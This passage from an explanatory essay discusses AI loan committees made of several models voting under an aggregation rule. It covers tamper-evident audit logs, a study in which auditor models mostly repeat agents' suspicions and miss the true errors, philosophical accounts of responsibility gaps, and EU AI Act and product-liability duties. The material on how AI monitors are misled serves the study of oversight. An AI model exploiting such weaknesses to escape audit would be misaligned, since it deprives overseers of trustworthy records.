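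Storing only the vote totals leaves out too much, including how many members favour the loan. If each of the three conditions passes by 2 to 1, 27 combinations of individual votes could have produced that result. Two members favour the loan in three of these combinations, one does in 18, and none do in six.

Suppose the lender's policy is that a human must review every loan that all members would refuse. The premise-based rule ignores the members' votes on the loan, so a developer may see no reason to store them. If the records contain only the totals for the conditions, nobody can determine whether the policy applied to a given case. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a policy depends on a field that the records omit, compliance is undecidable, however many other events the system logs. The developer therefore has to know what auditors will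 ask before deciding what to store.

Nian and colleagues say an audit needs to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, which components were responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Logs often omit the context, such as failed attempts. For example, the committee described earlier approves a certain loan in about 90% of runs. If a member of staff reruns it once after every refusal, approvals rise to 99%, but a log of final verdicts would not include the reruns.

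They distinguish four levels of protection for a log's trustworthiness. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. Digital signatures also let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

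This doesn't have to slow a committee down much. A program that checked agents' actions before they took effect and wrote signed, hash-chained records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, which they had not yet used for a complete audit of one system. A signature also can't show that an entry is true, so if M2 misreads a bank statement, the log will preserve the mistake.

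Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, also distinguishes records that let an auditor replay a decision from records that let an auditor evaluate it. The nine votes on the conditions and the rule are enough to reproduce the loan committee's approval. To judge whether the approval was reasonable, the auditor also needs the documents each member saw.

### Auditors that repeat what they read

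A lender with thousands of verdicts to check may use another model as the auditor, but that model might simply repeat what the members reported. Arslan tested this in a simulated supply chain of six steps, with one agent in charge of each. In the faulty cases, Arslan planted an error in one of the first five steps. Agents that noticed a problem filed a report with their observations and the step where they thought it had started. A separate model then read the reports and had to name the step where the error began.

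In 95% of cases, the auditing model named a step that one of the agents had suggested. When none of the suggestions was right, it found the correct step in only 4.1% of cases for chains of GPT-4.1 mini agents, compared with 20% for random guessing. When given the original documents from the same cases, it found the correct step 60.3% of the time. The model could therefore find many of these errors, but the agents' reports misled it.

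Arslan then deleted a single clause from each report, the one naming the suspected step, and left everything else unchanged.

| Agents in the chain | Was the true step among their suggestions? | Auditor's accuracy with the suggestions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

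Removing the suggestions helped a lot when they were wrong and did some harm when they were right. On these figures, removing them improves accuracy overall if they are wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. A lender could estimate that share from old cases with known errors. Stronger auditing models were also misled by wrong suggestions. Removing these raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5% on the GPT-4.1 mini chains. In a second simulation, about software development, removing wrong suggestions helped even more, and removing right ones did no clear harm.

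The auditor also did little to filter out false alarms. In 7,996 cases with no error and no complaint from any agent, it accused nobody. But when an agent wrongly reported a problem, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases for one chain model and 62.6% for the other.

Arslan's agents worked in sequence and didn't vote, but an auditor of the loan committee would read similar reports. The auditor needs the members' conclusions, because those are the votes, but it doesn't have to see them first. The lender could store the conclusions separately from the evidence. The auditing model would first decide from the credit report whether there is a debt, and then receive the judgments of M1, M2 and M3.

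## Who answers for the committee's verdict

An audit can show how each model judged an application and how the rule turned those judgments into a verdict. It doesn't settle who owes an explanation, an apology or money to someone harmed by the verdict.

Suppose the members vote as they did in the original loan example, and the applicant's only problem is an income too low to repay the loan. M2 is right about all three conditions, while M1 and M3 both miss the low income and refuse for mistaken reasons. The committee approves the loan under the premise-based rule, although all three members would refuse it and nobody at the lender has looked at the application. Two years later, the borrower defaults and loses a house.

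### Responsibility gaps

Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap if the people involved bear less responsibility, all told, than a person would have borne for doing the same thing. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes a stricter definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs if and only if:

1. a "merely minimal agent", which can act but which we don't hold responsible, does something;
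2. no one is responsible for it;
3. a human being who had done it would have been responsible.

The requirement of a minimal agent excludes floods and landslides because they are not anyone's actions. List relaxes the second condition so that a gap can also occur when some people are partly responsible but nobody is fully so.

Pettit's best-known example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in March 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found that the company running it was extremely sloppy, with poor routines of checking and management. Yet the courts penalised nobody in proportion to the disaster, because they could not find any individual seriously enough at fault. Pettit concludes that we can guard against such gaps in responsibility only by holding the company itself responsible.

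Moen doubts that the ferry is a typical case, because the standard examples involve groups with a clear decision procedure. He prefers another of Pettit's examples, which has the same structure as the loan committee. In it, a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm answers yes, by majority, to each of three questions, so the firm cuts pay to fund safety measures even though every member opposes the cut. Employees who feel wronged can't easily blame any of the three, since each can point to a consistent set of votes against the cut.

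Whether the bad loan meets Himmelreich's third condition depends on which human act we compare it with. A loan officer who approved the loan despite thinking the lender should refuse it would bear heavy responsibility for the lost house, much more than an officer who had checked the documents carefully and honestly concluded that all three conditions for the loan held. The committee's own judgments resemble the second officer's, since it accepted all three conditions, while its members' opinions on the loan resemble the first officer's. The second officer seems the closer comparison, but an imperfect one, because an officer who heard that three colleagues would all refuse the loan would normally look at the application again, and the software did not.

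It is also doubtful whether a committee that only counts votes is even a minimal agent. If it isn't, the approval is something the lender did with software, and we can ask directly who at the lender is responsible.

### Contributing to an act without being its agent

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that contributing to an act doesn't make someone the agent who performs it. A person's cerebellum contributes to the person's movements, but the person is the agent, and would still be the agent if another agent took over the cerebellum's work. List's argument answers a possible objection to Pettit, that a group can act only if its members do, so the members must be responsible for whatever it does.

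List holds that people are responsible for a group's actions only to the extent that they knowingly and willingly played certain roles in them. He applies almost the same roles to AI systems.

| Role | List's examples for AI systems | The loan committee |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | An operator who knows what the system is doing and uses it willingly | Staff who run the software and pay out the loans |
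| Authorising | An owner, provider or regulator | Directors who approved its use |
| Design | A manufacturer or software designer | The developer who chose the rule, and the vendors who trained the models |

List sees no reason to expect that the responsibility of everyone in these roles will always add up to what we would assign to a person who did the same thing.

A simpler test of responsibility would be whether a member voted for the outcome. List's counterexample is a court that finds a defendant liable under the premise-based rule, although each of its three judges thinks a different condition for liability is unmet. By this test, no judge would be responsible for the ruling. Asking whose vote changed the outcome also fails, because no single vote changes the outcome of a unanimous decision.

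List mentions a better criterion from legal theory, which counts a contribution if it is a necessary part of some set of contributions that would have been enough for the outcome. In a 3 to 0 vote, any two votes are enough, so each vote counts because it is a necessary part of some pair. In the court example, each judge's two votes in favour of the conditions count as well.

Meeting this criterion makes someone a contributor, but List also requires contributors to act knowingly. A judge knows the court's procedure and can object to it, so it is reasonable to ask all three judges to defend a ruling that none of them wanted. M1, M2 and M3 have no information that the committee exists, so none of them knowingly plays any of the three roles. The people who knowingly play those roles are all outside the committee.

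### Two links between people and the verdict

List distinguishes how group agents depend on people from how AI systems do. A group consists of its members, so its attitudes are plausibly determined by theirs. But the impossibility theorems show that the group's view on a question need not follow from its members' views on that question, which helps to answer the argument that the group's responsibility reduces to theirs.

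List has no such theorem for AI systems and doesn't think he needs one. A system's outputs don't supervene on its makers' attitudes at all, because the makers only cause it to exist and to work in a certain way. He compares the makers to parents, who shape their children but normally aren't responsible for what the children do as adults.

Tracing the bad loan back to people through the models takes two steps. The models' judgments and the rule together constitute the committee's verdict, and the models' developers are connected to those judgments only by causation. Responsibility can be lost at either step. At the first, no model's conclusion about the loan matches the verdict. At the second, the vendors trained M1 and M3 but didn't decide how either model would interpret this applicant's payslips, and they may have tested both models diligently.

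Responsibility for the verdict can be traced more directly to the developer who chose the aggregation rule. List's contrast between the two links leaves this developer out. The developer isn't a member of the committee, but has much more control over how it combines judgments than a vendor has over what a model will output.

### Does whoever chose the rule answer for the verdict?

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a description of an organised group has to include its decision method as well as its members. She concluded that the group's responsibility doesn't simply pass to each member. This suggests also looking at whoever supplied the method when assigning responsibility.

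The usual argument for responsibility gaps in AI, that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, doesn't apply to the premise-based rule. An approval that every member opposed can surprise the developer only if nobody checked the possible profiles beforehand. Even where a machine is unpredictable, List doubts that this alone excuses the manufacturer.

A developer who could foresee a verdict wasn't necessarily wrong to choose the rule that produced it. Every rule for the loan committee has some drawback, so the developer isn't at fault just because the committee sometimes overrules all its members. The committee's verdict may even be correct in those cases. If each model independently misjudges each condition 10% of the time, as in the earlier estimates, the committee is nine times as likely to approve an applicant whom every member would reject when that applicant meets every condition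 as when their only problem is a low income. If these two kinds of applicant were equally common, about nine in ten of these approvals would be correct.

The developer can therefore give the borrower a decent argument for the rule. Having no human check on these cases is much harder to defend. They are so rare that staff could review every one at little cost, and a borrower can lose a house because of a mistake. The main ground for blame is the lack of a human check, whatever we think of the rule.

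The safeguard would not have caught most of the bad loans. On the same assumptions, when the committee approves an applicant whose only problem is a low income, all three models individually refuse the loan in only about 1 in 75 cases. In most of the other cases, two models miss the low income and favour the loan. For those loans, the quality of the models and the lender's decision to rely on them matter more than the rule.

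The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes answerability from accountability. People are answerable for a decision if they owe others reasons for it, and accountable if others may properly blame them for it. Whoever chose the rule is answerable for every verdict it produces, since they can explain why the lender counts votes this way. They are accountable only if they chose carelessly or left out a precaution they should have taken.

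Several people may share the choice. A developer might propose the premise-based rule and a director approve it. If the developer never mentioned that the software could approve loans that every model had refused, the developer bears more of the blame and the director less, because the director lacked information needed to judge the decision. A lender might also leave the software on its default setting without realising that it had a choice. The lender would still be answerable for using the software, but the company that set the default would also have to explain why it chose that setting.

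Nobody can list a synthesiser's possible verdicts in advance, so the developer can't foresee individual mistakes as it could with a fixed rule. But the developer chose a method whose behaviour nobody could check beforehand, and it needs a reason for that choice if a fixed rule would have worked.

### Could the committee itself be responsible?

Pettit and List hold that a company can be responsible for what it does, and List thinks that an AI system could be too, at least in principle. He warns against a tempting shortcut, which is to hold something responsible because we would otherwise have nobody to blame. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, however much we might want a culprit. For List, an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it meets three conditions:

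- it is a moral agent, which can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on those judgments;
- it has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it;
- it has control over which option it chooses.

Companies can meet the first condition through their procedures, for example by giving an ethics committee the power to stop a project. The loan committee doesn't meet it because its agenda covers only identity, income, debt and approval, not whether it would be right to lend to someone who might lose their house. A developer could add a proposition about harm to the borrower and let it block a loan, but voting on one more proposition would hardly enable the committee to consider the borrower's objections and change its practice in response.

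List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, can be held responsible. Where nobody can build a responsible system, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for harm even when not at fault. In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused.

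The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) argue that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. If they are right, we could morally blame only the people in List's three roles, not the committee or the lender as a company. The borrower could still sue the lender, since a legal system can make a company pay without deciding whether it deserves blame.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that AI has not created a new kind of responsibility gap. If we look for responsible individuals, we face the familiar problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. If we stop looking for responsible individuals, we have to accept that collectives can be responsible.

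The first option describes much of the loan case, in which engineers at three vendors, a developer and several directors all played a part. But Da Silva points out that the problem of many hands is not quite the same as a responsibility gap, because a gap can arise in a committee of three. The two can also need different remedies. Good records help when it is hard to find out which of many people did something wrong. If everyone acted reasonably, the records will only show that nobody's fault is in proportion to the harm.

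### Should someone pay without being at fault?

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both halves of his proposal. Requiring moral agency could keep useful systems off the market, such as one that diagnoses patients better than doctors do but can't reason about ethics. Regulators could instead monitor how well such a system performs and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous.

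The objection to strict liability is that it looks unfair on List's own terms. He begins with cases in which nobody is fully responsible, then makes someone pay as if they were. A company's members constitute it, and some of them have agreed to take on legal responsibility, so we can at least look among them for suitable people to hold liable. According to the reply, people have no such relationship to an AI system. Developers can't fully predict how an adaptive system will change after they sell it, and a hospital that buys it may not notice every change.

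The members of an AI committee are models, which can't pay compensation or apologise, so looking for someone responsible among them is futile. This supports the reply. But the lender's position is quite different from the hospital's. The lender chose the models, wrote the lending policy, adopted the rule and earns the interest. It can also compare the committee's verdicts with the members' votes every day. So it seems fair to make the lender bear the cost of the committee's mistakes, even if no employee did anything wrong.

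This is compatible with the reply, on which a company can be liable for what its systems do. On that view, this is ordinary corporate responsibility and needs no special theory of AI. That seems right for the loan committee, but List's proposal matters more for systems that no single organisation controls.

The reply also suggests no-fault insurance, at least for medical AI, to compensate victims without blaming anyone. A similar scheme for lending could cover the borrower's losses, but it would not explain why the committee approved the loan, so the lender would still have to answer for that.

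### What the EU AI Act requires of the lender

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to firms according to their role. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses, the National Law Review reports. One reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready.

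Under the Act, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A firm can be both. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or changes its use to a high-risk one. The lender's duties therefore depend on how it obtained the committee.

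| How the lender gets its committee | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Builds it from three vendors' models and runs it under its own name | Lender | Lender |
| Buys a finished loan committee from a software company | Software company | Lender |
| Buys one and substantially modifies it | Lender | Lender |
| Uses a general-purpose service that combines several models to judge loans | Lender | Lender |

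Replacing the aggregation rule could count as a substantial modification, since it can reverse verdicts without any change to the models. A lender that bought a committee with a veto rule and changed only that setting, to the premise-based rule, might become the committee's provider.

A provider has to build in automatic logging and make sure that the system as a whole meets the Act's requirements. If the lender combines three vendors' models itself, it can't meet this duty just by collecting a certificate that each model works. The vendors have their own obligations as model suppliers, but supplying a member doesn't by itself make a vendor the provider of the loan committee.

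The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces that part of the Act, requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs. For the loan committee, a useful agreement would require each vendor to give notice before updating its model. If M2's vendor changed M2 without notice, the committee could start approving different loans even though the lender had changed nothing. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest. For example, one of the three vendors might be reselling a model that another company trained.

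As deployer, the lender has further duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system and tell people when AI helps to make a decision about them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires a deployer to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it to judge creditworthiness. That assessment would be a good time for the lender to decide what to do with loans that every model refuses.

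Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. The borrower in the example defaulted after two years. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could no longer show how M1, M2 and M3 had voted, so six months would be hard to defend as an appropriate period for loans. The Act doesn't explicitly require a committee's log to contain each member's vote. It requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a lender might believe that vote totals are enough.

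### When several firms are liable

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, so the borrower must use other laws to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

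If several firms are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a claimant can then recover from any of them without first working out each firm's share. The firm that pays can try to recover part of the money from the others under national law.

Most borrowers with bad loans can't claim under the directive, though, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A borrower who lost money because the lender approved an unaffordable loan, or an applicant whom the committee wrongly refused, would have to rely on other law, such as national rules on contracts and consumer credit.

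Suppose, however, that the lender put its committee into service in January 2027, and that losing the house gave the borrower medically recognised depression. The borrower might have a claim under the directive if a court found that the committee was defective and that the defect caused the illness. Both would be hard to prove. The lender could count as the manufacturer because it built the system for its own use. A vendor could also be liable if a defect in its model made the whole system defective.

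M2's vendor should be safe from liability. M2 judged all three conditions correctly, and although its votes on identity and debt were but-for causes of the approval, causing harm doesn't make a vendor liable unless there is a defect. M1 and M3 both misjudged the income, but one wrong answer doesn't show that a model is defective. The case against M1's vendor would be stronger if M1 regularly mistook yearly incomes for monthly ones.

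If a court held the lender and M1's vendor liable for 30,000 euros, the borrower could claim the whole sum from either, and the two firms would have to divide it between them. The lender could correctly point out that M1 misread the income, and the vendor that a different rule would have refused the loan. A calculation of causal credit can't settle this dispute by itself, because each model's share depends on what we imagine in its place. The firms would do better to agree in their contract on how to divide such costs.

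The directive would help the borrower less if all three models answered correctly and only the rule was at fault. The vendors would have supplied sound models, so the borrower's claim would be against the lender or the company that designed the committee.

### Treating the committee like a company

The lender is easy to find because it runs the committee. In the future, agents from many owners might find one another online, do a job together and then separate. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a more extreme version, in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. They expect it to be very difficult to assign each agent its share of responsibility for an outcome.

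One proposal is to borrow from corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity instead of its individual employees. Similar legal and technical structures could make a group of agents liable as a unit. For the loan committee, nobody would then have to decide how much M1 or M3 contributed to a bad loan. But the lender is already a legal entity that can pay, so making the committee a second one would add little.

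Making the committee a legal person could make things worse. A company can pay damages because it has assets, and its owners usually risk only what they invested. If the committee were a legal person with 1,000 euros, the lender could keep the profits from its loans and leave borrowers to sue a committee that could pay them at most 1,000 euros in total. List wants to stop firms from avoiding liability this way on the grounds that "the algorithm did it".

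Tomašev and colleagues propose several other measures to reduce this risk. Each agent would have a permanent digital identity tied to a verified legal owner, even if another agent had created it. Agents might have to deposit money before taking on a task with serious consequences, and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. Insurers would charge higher premiums for riskier agents and could refuse to cover those without adequate controls.

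If three vendors' agents formed a committee by themselves, an injured person could pursue the registered owners, and insurance would help ensure there was money to pay. But as the loan example shows, three careful agents can reach a harmful verdict through a badly chosen rule, and nobody would lose a deposit for that if the deposit covers only malicious or negligent acts by individual agents. The insurance would have to cover the committee's verdicts as well as its members' mistakes, and the insurer would need to know the rule before setting a premium.
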